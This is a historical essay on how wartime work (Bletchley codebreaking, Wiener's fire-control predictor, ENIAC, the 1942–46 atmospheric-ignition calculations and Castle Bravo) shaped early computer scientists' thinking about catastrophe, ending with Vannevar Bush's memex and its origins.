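# How the Second World War and the nuclear arms race shaped early computer scientists' views of catastrophic risk

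## Which war projects did the founders of computing work on?

Many founders of computer science and artificial intelligence worked on military projects during the Second World War, including codebreaking, radar, the aiming of anti-aircraft guns and the atomic bomb. Over the next two decades, as the United States and the Soviet Union built up nuclear arsenals, several of them wrote that technology might end civilisation. They proposed quite different remedies. Some wanted better tools for human thinking, the statistician I. J. Good thought survival depended on a machine cleverer than any human, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener urged scientists to refuse certain work. John von Neumann, in *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), trusted simply in sensible day-to-day judgement. To judge whether these views were a reaction to the war and to Hiroshima, we first need to know what each of them did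 between 1939 and 1945.

### Bletchley Park

Alan Turing, a Cambridge mathematician who in 1936 had described an abstract machine able to carry out any computation, reported to Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, on 4 September 1939, the day after Britain declared war. He took on the German navy's version of the Enigma cipher machine, which was reputed to be unbreakable. *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* (Zabell, 2023) draws on declassified papers to explain why the naval version was so difficult to break. Naval operators chose three wheels from a set of eight, which gave 336 possible orders (8 × 7 × 6), compared with 60 for the army and air force. That was too many for the Bombes, the electromechanical devices that searched through settings.

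Turing used statistics to test guessed settings. For each piece of evidence, he worked out how many times more probable it would be if the guess were right than if it were wrong, and scored it as ten times the base-ten logarithm of that ratio. Evidence that was twice as probable if the guess were right scored about 3. His staff could then add the scores instead of multiplying the ratios.

Good arrived on 27 May 1941, the year he took his Cambridge doctorate in pure mathematics, and learned the method in Turing's section, Hut 8. In September 1943 he moved to the Newmanry, where the mathematician Max Newman's staff attacked a German army teleprinter cipher with Colossus, an electronic machine that rapidly compiled statistics on intercepted messages. Good (2004) described himself in his curriculum vitae as the main statistician under Turing, Hugh Alexander and Newman in turn. None of them could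 talk about the work, and the approved phrase was that they had "worked in the Foreign Office". Good kept to it until 1976.

### The American laboratories

Vannevar Bush oversaw a large share of scientific war work in the United States. He was an electrical engineer who had built the differential analyser, a mechanical calculating machine, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). From 1941 he headed the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the government agency that paid universities and companies for weapons research. The atomic bomb programme was part of this agency until the Army began to take over in the summer of 1942 (Lewis, 2021, *Trinity by the Numbers*).

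Wiener, also at MIT, wrote to Bush in September 1940, at the height of the German air raids on Britain, to offer his services (Najafi and Galison, 2003, *The Ontology of the Enemy*). He spent the next two years on a device to help gunners hit aircraft.

Von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, consulted for several military establishments. He began at the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory in Aberdeen, Maryland, which calculated the flight of shells. In *Defense in Atomic War*, a mid-1950s reminiscence, he recalled arriving there as a supposed expert who was "a complete ignoramus" in the respect that mattered. From the autumn of 1943 he also advised Los Alamos, the secret laboratory in New Mexico that designed the atomic bomb. There he argued for implosion, the method used in the Nagasaki bomb, in which shaped explosives squeeze a core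 of nuclear material until it can sustain a chain reaction.

Two others held humbler posts. Douglas Engelbart later designed some of the first interactive computer systems. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute's *Military Service*, he trained as a Navy radio and radar technician in 1944 and 1945, served in the Philippines, and left the service on 9 August 1946. He reached the islands only around the time of Japan's surrender. Edmund Berkeley, an insurance actuary, served in the Navy and worked at Harvard with the Mark I, a huge electromechanical calculator that Howard Aiken had designed and IBM had built.

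### What electronic computing was in 1945

Until the 1940s a "computer" was a person. Los Alamos employed about 25 of them at the peak, many of them scientists' wives or members of the Women's Army Corps. They used desk calculators and passed pieces of a problem along the table. In the spring of 1944 the laboratory added IBM punched-card machines, which businesses used for accounting. The physicist Richard Feynman staged a race between the human computers and the machines. Lewis reports that they nearly tied for two days, until the people tired and the machines pulled ahead. The first implosion problem still took three months on the machines. The operators later cut that to about three weeks by running several problems at once.

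Electronic machines had far fewer moving parts than machines like the Mark I. They switched current with vacuum tubes instead of relays, which work by moving a piece of metal. The physicist David Deutsch, quoted in Cooper's *The Machine as Data* (2015), says tubes are about a hundred times as fast as relays. Very few large electronic machines existed by the end of 1945. One design was Colossus, whose second version Good helped to specify in 1943. MacTutor's *Irving John Good* quotes a description of Colossus as the first large-scale digital computer "but not quite general-purpose", and the machines were only used to break codes.

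The American machine was ENIAC, at the University of Pennsylvania. *Neutronics Calculation Advances at Los Alamos* (Sood, Forster and colleagues, 2021) lists it as having 18,000 tubes, weighing 30 tons and covering 1,800 square feet. The Army wanted it for firing tables, the printed sheets gunners used to aim. According to U.S. Army Ordnance, the contract dates from 5 June 1943 and the first commitment was $61,700; nine supplements brought the total to $486,804.22. ENIAC had no programming language and, at first, no stored program. Six women the Army had recruited used the logical diagrams to teach themselves how to set it up. A typical problem required thousands of cable connections, which took several days to plug in.

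ENIAC's builders finished it too late for use in the war. Its first real job, in December 1945, came from Los Alamos, whose physicists wanted to know how much tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen, it would take to ignite a hydrogen bomb. The Army announced the machine publicly on 15 February 1946. Von Neumann had learned of it in the summer of 1944 from Herman Goldstine, who supervised the project for the Army.

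In 1945 the customers for large electronic computers were armies and codebreakers, but the idea of such machines predated their funding. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) recalled sending Bush a memorandum in 1940 that proposed a machine with numerical arithmetic, electronic tubes, the binary scale, built-in logical decisions and a fast erasable memory. Bush did not think it urgent enough for the war. Wiener claimed little credit because he thought similar ideas were already circulating, but his list fairly describes the machines that engineers built a decade later.

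### Wiener's anti-aircraft predictor

At long range a heavy shell took about 20 seconds to reach its target. A bomber at 200 miles an hour covers nearly 2,000 yards in that time, and a burst counted as a hit only within about 40 yards, so the gunner had to aim at a place where the aircraft was not yet. The obvious method was to extend a straight line. Suppose an instrument puts the aircraft 1,000 yards along its course ten seconds ago and 2,000 yards along it now. It has covered 1,000 yards in ten seconds, so in another twenty it should cover 2,000 more and reach 4,000. As a formula, the forecast is three times the present position minus twice the position ten seconds ago. But pilots swerve, air is bumpy, and the people tracking the aircraft make errors, which the formula multiplies. Wiener (1942), in *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control*, replaced the two readings with eleven,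 one for each second from the present back to ten seconds before, and gave each its own weight:

forecast for second n + 20 = Y₀Xₙ + Y₁Xₙ₋₁ + … + Y₁₀Xₙ₋₁₀

Here Xₙ is the position at second n, and the Ys are the weights. To find the weights, he used the track of a real flight to measure how closely its movement in one second resembled its movement one, two, three or more seconds earlier, which statisticians call autocorrelation. He then solved for the weights that minimized the forecast's average squared error.

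Wiener's method did not help the gunners. On one recorded flight it scored 43 hits against 41 for straight-line prediction. On a second flight, using the weights from the first, it scored 48 against 53. Wiener knew that part of the trouble was his use of squared error, which penalises a wild miss far more than a moderate one, even though a shell that bursts 100 yards away is about as useless as one that bursts a mile away. He put most of the blame on the twenty-second interval, which gave an aircraft ample time to change course. In January 1943 he told Warren Weaver, who ran the fire-control research, that a proper design would need data from tens and probably hundreds of flights, and that any great improvement would come too late to matter in the war. Wiener's biographers Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman confirm in *Technology and Society* that the device never saw combat.

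Wiener's attempt to predict the paths of aircraft for anti-aircraft guns failed, but it led to a general method of forecasting, which he set out in a classified monograph in 1942. The method needs only a series of measurements in order of time, whether of an aeroplane or a telephone signal. *How Large Language Models (LLMs) Extrapolate* (Cao, 2025) traces the idea to present-day chatbots. It loosely calls the original problem missile guidance, although the guns fired ordinary shells.

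The theory also had to describe people mathematically, because a human gunner tracked the target and a human pilot flew it. Wiener's engineer, Julian Bigelow, built a laboratory version in which a person chased one spot of light across a wall with another, using a control designed to mislead the hand. The two men concluded that voluntary movement depends on feedback, in which the gap between where the hand is and where it should be guides the next correction. If a correction is too strong, the hand overshoots, which sets off a larger correction the other way. They asked Arturo Rosenblueth, a physiologist, whether any patients moved like this, and he immediately said that some did. In "purpose tremor", often a result of injury to the cerebellum, a person who reaches for a pencil swings past it and back. The three published a joint paper in 1943. By 1947 Wiener and his circle had named the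 study of control and communication in animals and machines "cybernetics", from the Greek for steersman.

### The nuclear timeline

Four dates matter for what these people wrote afterwards.

- **August 1945.** The United States destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August, three weeks after the first test in New Mexico.
- **August 1949.** The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb. Fear of Soviet bombers then led the Americans to build SAGE, an air defence system that linked radars to large real-time computers.
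- **November 1952.** The United States exploded the first full hydrogen device, on a Pacific atoll. Its yield was around ten megatons, several hundred times that of the Hiroshima bomb.
- **October 1962.** American reconnaissance aircraft found Soviet missiles in Cuba, and the two governments came close to nuclear war.

*Cybernetics* appeared in the short period when only one country had the bomb. Von Neumann wrote his essay on technology after the first hydrogen device was tested, and Good published his paper on ultraintelligent machines in 1965, after the Cuban missile crisis.

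### Words and evidence

None of them used the term "existential risk", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in a 2002 paper for risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Von Neumann wrote of a "crisis", of "destruction" and of whether people could "survive", and Good wrote of "the survival of man". In 1950, Wiener wrote that scientific warfare was driving humanity "head over heels into the ocean of our own destruction". These words are vaguer than Bostrom's. Von Neumann's essay contains no estimate of how many people a nuclear war would kill, so equating his "crisis" with "existential risk" would make it more exact than he did.

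Claims about motives need similar caution, because the evidence for them varies widely in quality. The best evidence is a document written at the time someone formed an idea or made a decision. In his report of December 1942, for example, Wiener told the people funding his work that it had not succeeded, even though he had every reason to present it favorably.

Recollections are weaker evidence, even when they are honest. Decades after the war, Good dated his move to the Newmanry first to October 1943 and later to April. Zabell prefers September, based on an internal history that the head of Hut 8 wrote in 1945. An error of a few months hardly matters for a transfer between offices, but a similar error about when a fear began, or what prompted it, would matter a great deal. The evidence about Engelbart relies heavily on such recollections. The first session of Stanford University's oral history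 *Douglas Engelbart* (1986) took place more than forty years after his Navy training. Because of secrecy, Good could not have credited Bletchley Park in print in 1965 even if it had been his main inspiration, so his silence about it then proves little.

In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, James Barrat describes a "link in my mind" between Good's codebreaking and his 1965 paper. The idea is that machines had helped to defeat a mortal threat once, so perhaps a cleverer one could do it again. This is plausible, but it is Barrat's inference. He reports that Good himself, in an interview published in 1996, attributed the paper to an interest in artificial neural networks.

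## How was a risk to all life first calculated?

In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists planning the atomic bomb asked whether exploding one could ignite the Earth's atmosphere and kill everything on the planet. They used physics to work out an answer, in perhaps the earliest attempt to calculate what Bostrom later called an existential risk. One future computer scientist said he had checked the arithmetic for such a calculation.

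### Teller's question

The group met in Berkeley, California, late in June, under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became director of Los Alamos. *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961) lists nine participants, among them Hans Bethe, Edward Teller, Emil Konopinski and Stanley Frankel. Much of the discussion was about a second kind of bomb. An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Teller wanted to use its heat to start fusion, the joining of light nuclei, in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen.

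If a fission bomb could ignite deuterium, it might also ignite other light elements, including nitrogen, which makes up nearly four-fifths of the air. In a 1991 interview, transcribed by Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled that Teller came into the office one day and pointed out that two nitrogen nuclei might collide, turn into oxygen and carbon, and release a lot of energy. If that energy made the neighbouring air react as well, the burning would spread. Bethe worked out how easily two nitrogen nuclei could penetrate each other and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". He thought this quickly convinced Teller.

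Oppenheimer had meanwhile gone to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago and was spending part of the summer in Michigan. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), Compton later recalled that he and Oppenheimer decided more experiments were necessary to rule out the danger. According to Sandia's *Early Thermonuclear Weapon Development* (1969), Oppenheimer instead made the trip to report that a deuterium bomb might be possible. He may well have raised both the danger and the bomb, since one idea led to the other.

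The Germans had a similar worry. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the memoirs of Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue without limit and got no final answer.

### The energy balance

According to Bethe, Konopinski did the detailed work at Los Alamos and settled the matter before the first bomb test, called Trinity, in July 1945. The version now public is LA-602, a formerly secret report by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. Batzel (1975), in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, dates it 14 August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity. The report shows how the physicists reasoned, but we depend largely on their memories for what they knew before the test.

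Fusion heats the air and radiation cools it, so the burning dies out if the air always loses energy faster than it gains it. Since nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, the three physicists adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers" wherever they were unsure.

They started with the gain. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, they can form several different products. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed that every fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the yield when the products are magnesium and an alpha particle, which is a helium nucleus. They also assumed that any two nuclei that touched would fuse. This gave each nucleus a target area, or cross section, of 2 barns, where a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. In one version of the sum they kept this value at all energies. In the other they reduced it below about 8.6 MeV, where the electrical repulsion between nuclei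 keeps most of them apart. For the first version they found:

energy gained per nitrogen nucleus = 0.42 × √T MeV per microsecond

Here T is the temperature of the nuclei in MeV, and one MeV is nearly 12 billion degrees. At a temperature of 10 MeV, each nucleus gains about 1.3 MeV of energy per microsecond.

Next came the loss. Hot nuclei pass some of their energy to the electrons around them. An electron gives off X-rays whenever a nucleus bends its path, an effect known as bremsstrahlung, German for "braking radiation". Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry the energy away. The physicists had to find the electron temperature at which the electrons received energy from the nuclei exactly as fast as they radiated it. That gave them the rate of loss, which they divided by the rate of gain:

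safety factor = energy lost ÷ energy gained

The air cools when the factor, the ratio of energy lost to energy gained, is above 1. The factor is very large at low temperatures, because few nuclei approach closely enough to fuse. It falls as the air gets hotter, to a minimum of about 1.6 just above 10 MeV. At that temperature, each nucleus gains roughly 1.3 MeV per microsecond and loses roughly 2.1.

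"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" describes the narrow safety margin of 1.6 as disquieting. The margin falls that low only at about 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees, and a bomb would have to heat a great deal of air to that temperature. An alpha particle from the reaction travels about 57 metres through air before it gives up its energy, so most of these particles would escape from a smaller fireball and carry their energy away. Heating a sphere of air with a radius of 57 metres to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of about 1,500 tonnes of bomb material, even if all the energy went into the air. The paper estimates that at most 1 per cent would, which raises the requirement to 150,000 tonnes, compared with the roughly one kilogram that fissioned in the Trinity bomb.

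Konopinski, Marvin and Teller also expected the "inverse Compton effect", named after the same Arthur Compton, to stop the burning even if someone built a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres. In a very large fireball, X-rays would collide with hot electrons on their way out and take energy from them, so the radiation would cool the fireball even faster.

### What the physicists left open

The report ends less confidently than it begins. It concludes that it is "unreasonable to expect" that the nitrogen reaction could spread, and that unlimited spreading is even less likely. But its proof covers only a simple advancing front of burning air, and does not exclude "some other less simple mode of burning". The report warns that a deuterium bomb might be more dangerous than a fission bomb, because it would waste less of its energy as radiation. Even a fire that went out after a few hundred metres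 might contaminate the atmosphere "on a world-wide scale". The report calls for more work because the argument is complicated and lacks good experimental data.

Bethe (1946) had already made a simpler case to the public. Bethe estimated that a bomb heats the surrounding air or water to about a million degrees, while the centre of an ordinary star is at about 20 million. Stars contain the same common elements, and even there the carbon would take several million years to burn, which is too slow for an explosion by a factor of about 10¹⁴. The sun keeps burning because its heat escapes so slowly, whereas a small hot region in air or water cools almost at once. Bethe was confident about future bombs too, but still wanted a new check before every test of an improved design.

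Physicists kept checking. In the early 1950s, the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator to measure how often nitrogen nuclei fuse. Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists who made the measurements, said that for security reasons nobody told him their purpose directly. Wiescher and Langanke report that the nuclei fused less readily than LA-602 had assumed.

In 1975 Roger Batzel, director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, had his staff recalculate the problem by computer. They made the nitrogen cross section at high energies five times as large as the touching-spheres value, and simulated the release of 375 megatons in a fraction of a microsecond. (A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT.) The reactions in the air stopped after adding less than 2.5 per cent to the energy of the explosion. They also simulated a 500-megaton explosion in a sea with more than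 100 times the real concentration of deuterium, where the later burning added 0.006 per cent to the energy. Batzel concluded that neither air nor sea could sustain such a reaction.

### Where "three in a million" comes from

LA-602 does not estimate the probability of disaster. Its safety factor compares two rates of energy flow, and a factor of 1.6 does not translate into odds. The often-quoted odds of three in a million come from a magazine article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after talking to Compton. In a passage reproduced by Inside Science, Buck reports that Compton said he would not have gone ahead if the chance of vaporising the Earth had come out at more than about three in a million, and that calculation "proved the figures slightly less".

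In that passage, three in a million is the highest probability that Compton was willing to accept. In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, treated this limit in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* as the probability that the wartime physicists had found. The addendum to Horgan's interview misstates the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

Bethe rejected all of this, replying to Dudley that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" but impossible. In 1991 he added that Compton had kept worrying because he had never seen Bethe's calculation or Konopinski's better one. Compton had died in 1962 and could not respond. It seems safest to treat the number as a journalist's report of what one administrator remembered seventeen years after Oppenheimer's visit.

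Bethe was right about the physics. Wiescher and Langanke object that, without measured cross sections, nobody in 1945 could strictly call ignition impossible. This makes little practical difference for Trinity, because the bomb was too small by a factor of about 100 million even on assumptions chosen to exaggerate the danger. The objection matters more for the much larger bombs that Teller had in mind.

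Even when a calculation shows that something is impossible, the person who has to decide might reasonably give it some probability, because they may doubt the theory or suspect a mistake. Bethe granted in 1946 that some scientists might see "a remote chance" that the theory was wrong. He thought this trivial beside the "immeasurably greater danger" that nations would fight a war with atomic weapons, and he wanted readers to worry about war instead.

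### Richard Hamming checks the sum

Most of the people in this episode were physicists, but Richard Hamming was a mathematician who became one of the leading computer scientists of his generation. At Bell Laboratories he invented codes that let a machine find and correct errors in its own data, and in 1968 he won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. According to Ricochet's *Quote of the Day*, he left a teaching post in Louisville for Los Alamos in April 1945, about three months before Trinity. He helped run the laboratory's calculating machines.

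Hamming recalled that shortly before the test, a man asked him to check some arithmetic. He planned to pass the job to a subordinate, but when the man told him it was "the probability that the test bomb will ignite the whole atmosphere", he decided to check it himself. The next day he reported that the arithmetic seemed correct, but that he could not vouch for the formulas for the nuclear reactions because nobody had been able to do experiments at the energies in question. The man replied that he had asked for a check of the arithmetic, not the physics, and left.

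Hamming wrote that he then asked himself what he had done, since he had helped risk all known life without understanding an essential part of the calculation. He was pacing the corridor when a friend asked what was wrong and told him not to worry, because no one would ever blame him.

Hamming's story was published only in 1998, after his death, in the article "Mathematics on a Distant Planet". Davis, in *Richard Hamming*, traces the article to a luncheon talk in San Francisco on 22 February 1997, nearly 52 years after the events. Hamming's "probability" is hard to reconcile with LA-602, which contains no probability, and with Bethe's statement that the question was closed before the test. He may have remembered the wrong word for a ratio, or he may have checked a different calculation. But his complaint about the missing experiments was accurate. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had made the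 same complaint in LA-602, their 1946 report, which remained secret for more than 25 years.

It is less clear how the experience affected him. *Sorcerer's Apprentices* suggests that Los Alamos probably made him sceptical of some of the finer points of mathematics. That suggestion is a biographical inference about his taste in mathematics, not his view of catastrophic risk. He once remarked that he would not care to fly in an aeroplane whose flight depended on the difference between two definitions of the integral. His recollection is still the most direct link between the ignition problem and the computing profession. He remembered being frightened, though he did not build his career on that fear.

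### From the ignition problem to the computer

Teller's other question, whether a fission bomb could ignite deuterium, had a much larger effect on computing. The physics was similar, since fusion again had to release energy faster than radiation and escaping particles removed it, but this time the physicists hoped the burning would spread. At the end of 1945 their design, the "Super", was a long cylinder of liquid deuterium with a uranium bomb at one end. A chamber between them held a mixture of deuterium and tritium, which ignites more easily than deuterium alone.

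Los Alamos took this problem to ENIAC in December 1945. Frankel, who had been at the Berkeley meeting, prepared it with the physicist Nicholas Metropolis, and the runs continued into 1946. ENIAC could hold only twenty ten-digit numbers in its electronic memory, so they had to simplify the physics severely. The results encouraged Teller. In 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his colleague Cornelius Everett worked through the ignition problem by hand and found that the Super would need far more tritium than its supporters had supposed. Further work that year showed that the first ENIAC results had been wrong because the simplified calculation left out too much.

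Ulam had by then contributed a method that suited electronic machines much better. As he told it, he was playing solitaire while recovering from an illness in 1946 and wondered how often he could expect to win. The exact chance was too complicated to work out, but he could estimate it much more easily by playing a hundred games and counting the wins. He realised that he could treat neutrons the same way and discussed the idea with von Neumann, who drew up a detailed plan for running the method on a computer in March 1947. Metropolis named it Monte Carlo, after the casino.

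The computer follows one neutron at a time through a lump of uranium. It draws a random number to decide how far the neutron travels before it hits a nucleus, and another to decide whether the neutron bounces off, is absorbed or splits the nucleus. Laboratory measurements set the chance of each outcome. If the nucleus splits, the computer follows the new neutrons too. After thousands of these histories, it compares the number of neutrons in one generation with the number in the next. If 1,000 neutrons have produced 1,200, the chain reaction is growing. The answer is approximate, and halving the typical error requires following four times as many neutrons, which is tedious for a person with a desk calculator but easy for a machine. A team that included Metropolis and Klara von Neumann, John's wife and one of the first programmers, ran the first such calculations on ENIAC in the spring of 1948.

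Von Neumann was also building a computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. His first chief engineer, Julian Bigelow, had worked with Wiener on the anti-aircraft predictor. In the summer of 1951, a year before the Institute showed the machine to the public, it ran a thermonuclear problem for Los Alamos day and night for about sixty days. Von Neumann had been planning the computer since 1945, and he wanted it for weather forecasting and pure science as well as for weapons work. Trapani's *Like the Web Is Part of the Spider*, a review of a novel, simplifies this into a bargain in which von Neumann offered the government a machine for the hydrogen bomb in return for the spare computing time.

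Work on the hydrogen bomb brought electronic computers money, urgent problems and a group of people who knew how to use them, but it did not give von Neumann the idea for such a machine. He was at the centre of that group, and he later argued that nobody could effectively ban dangerous technology.

### When the bomb physicists were wrong

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected about 6 megatons. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, a thousand times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, according to a caption in the 2025 republication of Bethe's *1950* (1950), an article about the hydrogen bomb.

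The designers counted on only lithium-6, the lighter of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, to produce tritium for the fusion. They mistakenly treated the heavier form, lithium-7, as practically inert, although it made up about 60 per cent of the lithium. In the explosion, fast neutrons split the lithium-7 as well, producing additional tritium that fused and greatly increased the yield.

Bravo casts some doubt on the ignition calculation because it shows that a competent group, with nine more years of experience than the Trinity physicists, could overlook a reaction that mattered. Bravo's yield was 2.5 times the forecast, and an error of that size would have been enough to overturn the safety factor taken alone. If the air gained energy 2.5 times as fast as Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed, their lowest value would fall from 1.6 to about 0.6.

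But the Bravo designers were trying to predict what would happen, so they left out a reaction they thought unimportant, whereas Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were looking for the worst case and had already assumed that every collision between nitrogen nuclei led to fusion. Their conclusion also depended on the temperature and volume of the heated air, where the margin was very large. Batzel later gave an argument that hardly depends on reaction rates. Even if all the nitrogen in a volume of air burned, more than 99 per cent of the energy would be in radiation once matter and radiation had reached the same temperature. That temperature would be below 1.5 keV, several thousand times lower than the 10 MeV at which the safety factor is smallest, and an overlooked reaction like the one in Bravo would not have closed that gap.

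Bravo did its damage through radioactive fallout, which drifted over inhabited islands. The American authorities moved 236 residents and some of their own personnel to another atoll and announced, "There were no burns. All were reported well." *Experiment in Annihilation* calls the statement false. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had mentioned radioactive contamination in one sentence of their report, and only for the case where the air had begun to burn.

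## Was Vannevar Bush's memex an answer to the war?

In July 1945, the month of the Trinity test, Vannevar Bush published an essay on what scientists should do once they stopped making weapons. He wanted them to build machines that would help people find and use what humanity already knew. The best known of these is the memex, an imaginary desk that would store a person's documents and link them together. Bush had worked out the core of the idea by 1939, so it does not fit well as a response to the war. Readers have often taken it as one because Bush was running American war research and ended the essay by warning that humanity might "perish in conflict". When he tried to do something about the atomic bomb, he turned to international agreements.

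### What scientists should do next

In *As We May Think*, Bush told readers of the *Atlantic Monthly* that biologists and doctors could mostly carry on with their old work after the war. He thought physicists had a harder problem, because they had left academic research to make "strange destructive gadgets" and now needed objectives "worthy of their best".

He proposed that they tackle the "growing mountain of research". Scientists were specialising more and more narrowly, yet still could not read everything in their own fields, let alone remember it. Bush wrote that Gregor Mendel's laws of genetics were lost for a generation because his paper did not reach the few people able to build on it. His complaint was that people still searched the growing literature with the methods of "the days of square-rigged ships", not that scientists published too much.

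Bush thought engineers could now do something about this because complicated machinery had become cheap and reliable. Leibniz's calculating machine had taken more labour to build than it could save, and the Victorian inventor Charles Babbage never produced his arithmetical machine. By 1945 factories were making radio tubes by the hundred million at thirty cents each. Microfilm would make records far less bulky, since a page shrunk a hundredfold in both height and width takes up a ten-thousandth of the area. At that scale the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would fit in a matchbox, and the film would cost a nickel.

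Better storage only adds to a record that people already cannot search. A library index sorts items into classes and subclasses, and each item normally sits in one place. Readers have to know the rules for finding that place, and they must start again on a new path for each item. Bush knew machines could speed up this kind of search. A card sorter could already list every employee of a factory who lived in Trenton and knew Spanish. But he thought the index itself was the wrong model, because the human mind "operates by association" and jumps directly from one item to the next. He wanted a machine that could do the same.

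Bush wrote that "for mature thought there is no mechanical substitute", and he gave machines only the repetitive parts of thinking, such as arithmetic and the steps of formal logic.

### How a trail works

The memex looks like an ordinary desk with slanting screens on top, a keyboard, and buttons and levers. Its owner buys most of the contents on microfilm and adds letters and notes by photographing them through a glass plate. It would take hundreds of years to fill, even at 5,000 new pages a day. To consult a book, the owner types its code, then pushes a lever to run through the pages one, ten or a hundred at a time.

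Bush called all of this conventional. The new part was the "trail", a lasting chain of links between documents. To make one, the owner:

1. names the trail, writes the name in a code book and types it on the keyboard;
2. brings up two documents side by side, each with blank spaces along the bottom;
3. sets a pointer to one space on each document and presses a single key.

The memex then writes the trail's code word in both spaces and marks each document with a pattern of dots that gives the other's number. Whenever either document is on a screen, the owner can press a button below the code word. A photocell reads the dots, and the memex brings up the other document. The owner can add any number of documents to the trail and can put the same document in many trails.

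Bush's main example of the memex in use is a study of weapons, a slightly odd choice for a peaceful machine. The owner wants to know why the short Turkish bow apparently outperformed the English longbow in the Crusades. He finds a sketchy encyclopaedia article and links it to a passage in a history book. When he realises that the answer depends on how springy the materials were, he starts a side trail through textbooks on elasticity and tables of physical constants, and adds a page of his own analysis. Several years later, while talking to a friend about how people resist useful innovations, he remembers that the Europeans never adopted the better bow. He calls up the trail and copies all of it for the friend's memex.

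In *Emanuel Goldberg, Electronic Document Retrieval, and Vannevar Bush's Memex* (1992), the information scientist Michael Buckland argues that a trail is just an index term under another name. "Superiority of the Turkish bow" is a subject heading that one reader has attached to the documents he found relevant. Another reader would have chosen differently, and so would the same reader after learning more, so a trail goes out of date as its owner learns.

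Bush had a partial answer to Buckland's objection. He expected a new profession of "trail blazers", who would make trails for others, and encyclopaedias that came with trails already in them. This would help beginners, who need someone else's judgement of what is relevant, but it would not stop trails from going stale. The objection is a problem for anyone who hopes that the memex would make humanity as a whole wiser, because that hope depends on trails remaining useful to people other than their makers.

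### What Bush had written by 1939

Bush later said he began work on the memex in the early 1930s. The evidence is firmer for 1937, when he described a similar device in a letter to Warren Weaver, who later supervised Wiener's anti-aircraft work. Two years later Bush wrote "Mechanization and the Record", the first long description of the machine. Monoskop's *Vannevar Bush* lists it as a 1939 article in *Fortune*, but Buckland says Bush wrote it in 1939 and published it in 1945.

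The two versions share their central argument. Barnet (2008), in *The Technical Evolution of Vannevar Bush's Memex*, reports that Bush began both with the difficulty of using the great mass of human records. According to Barnet, the passage in which Bush criticises indexes and says the mind works by association is identical in the versions of 1939, 1945 and 1967, and is the only block of text that never changed. *From Memex to Hypertext* (Nyce and Kahn, 1991) lists a "Memorandum Regarding Memex" from 1941 in its contents, so Bush apparently also had the name by then.

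The 1945 text also contains at least one leftover from an earlier draft. Bush writes that a talking machine called the Voder was shown "at a recent World Fair", which was the 1939 fair in New York.

Bush based the memex on machines his team was already building. From 1938 to 1940 they worked on the Rapid Selector, a machine for searching microfilm. Eastman Kodak and National Cash Register, which hoped to use it for business records, each contributed $10,000. In such a selector, each frame of film holds a document and a pattern of opaque dots that codes its subject. The operator inserts a card punched with the pattern for the subject he wants, and the film runs between a lamp and a photocell. When the dots cover every hole in the card, the photocell goes dark and triggers a copy of that frame. Bush's version used a flash lasting a millionth of a second, so the film did not have to stop. He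 hoped to check 60,000 items a minute. Emanuel Goldberg, an engineer in Dresden, had demonstrated a slower machine on the same principle in 1931, apparently without Bush's knowledge.

Like Bush, the novelist H. G. Wells expected a great deal from microfilm. In 1938 he was already promising "a complete planetary memory for all mankind".

The Rapid Selector had a military ancestor. In 1935 the US Navy asked Bush for a fast machine to help break ciphers, and he designed the Comparator, which counted how often the same letters coincided in two messages. It did not start when the Navy unpacked it in Washington, but Bush reused much of its design in the Selector and the memex. This reuse is the best evidence that military work shaped the memex, but that work was peacetime codebreaking, and it does not show that the memex was a response to fear that science might destroy civilisation.

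Bush must have added the opening after 1939, since it is about scientists finishing their war work. But he had already compared tools for thought with weapons in the 1939 draft. In a sentence Barnet quotes, he wrote that future aids to thought deserved as much attention as "new ways of extracting natural resources, or of killing men". He meant that the subject was equally interesting, and did not claim that better tools for thought would stop the killing.

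The warning at the end is harder to date. If Barnet is right that only the passage on indexing stayed the same, Bush must have changed the ending at least once between 1939 and 1967. The first draft may still have contained a similar warning, which would hardly have been surprising in 1939.

### What Bush did about the bomb

Bush thought about controlling the atomic bomb long before it existed. According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, he and President Roosevelt discussed "after-war control" at some length on 9 October 1941, two months before the United States entered the war, but nothing came of the discussion.

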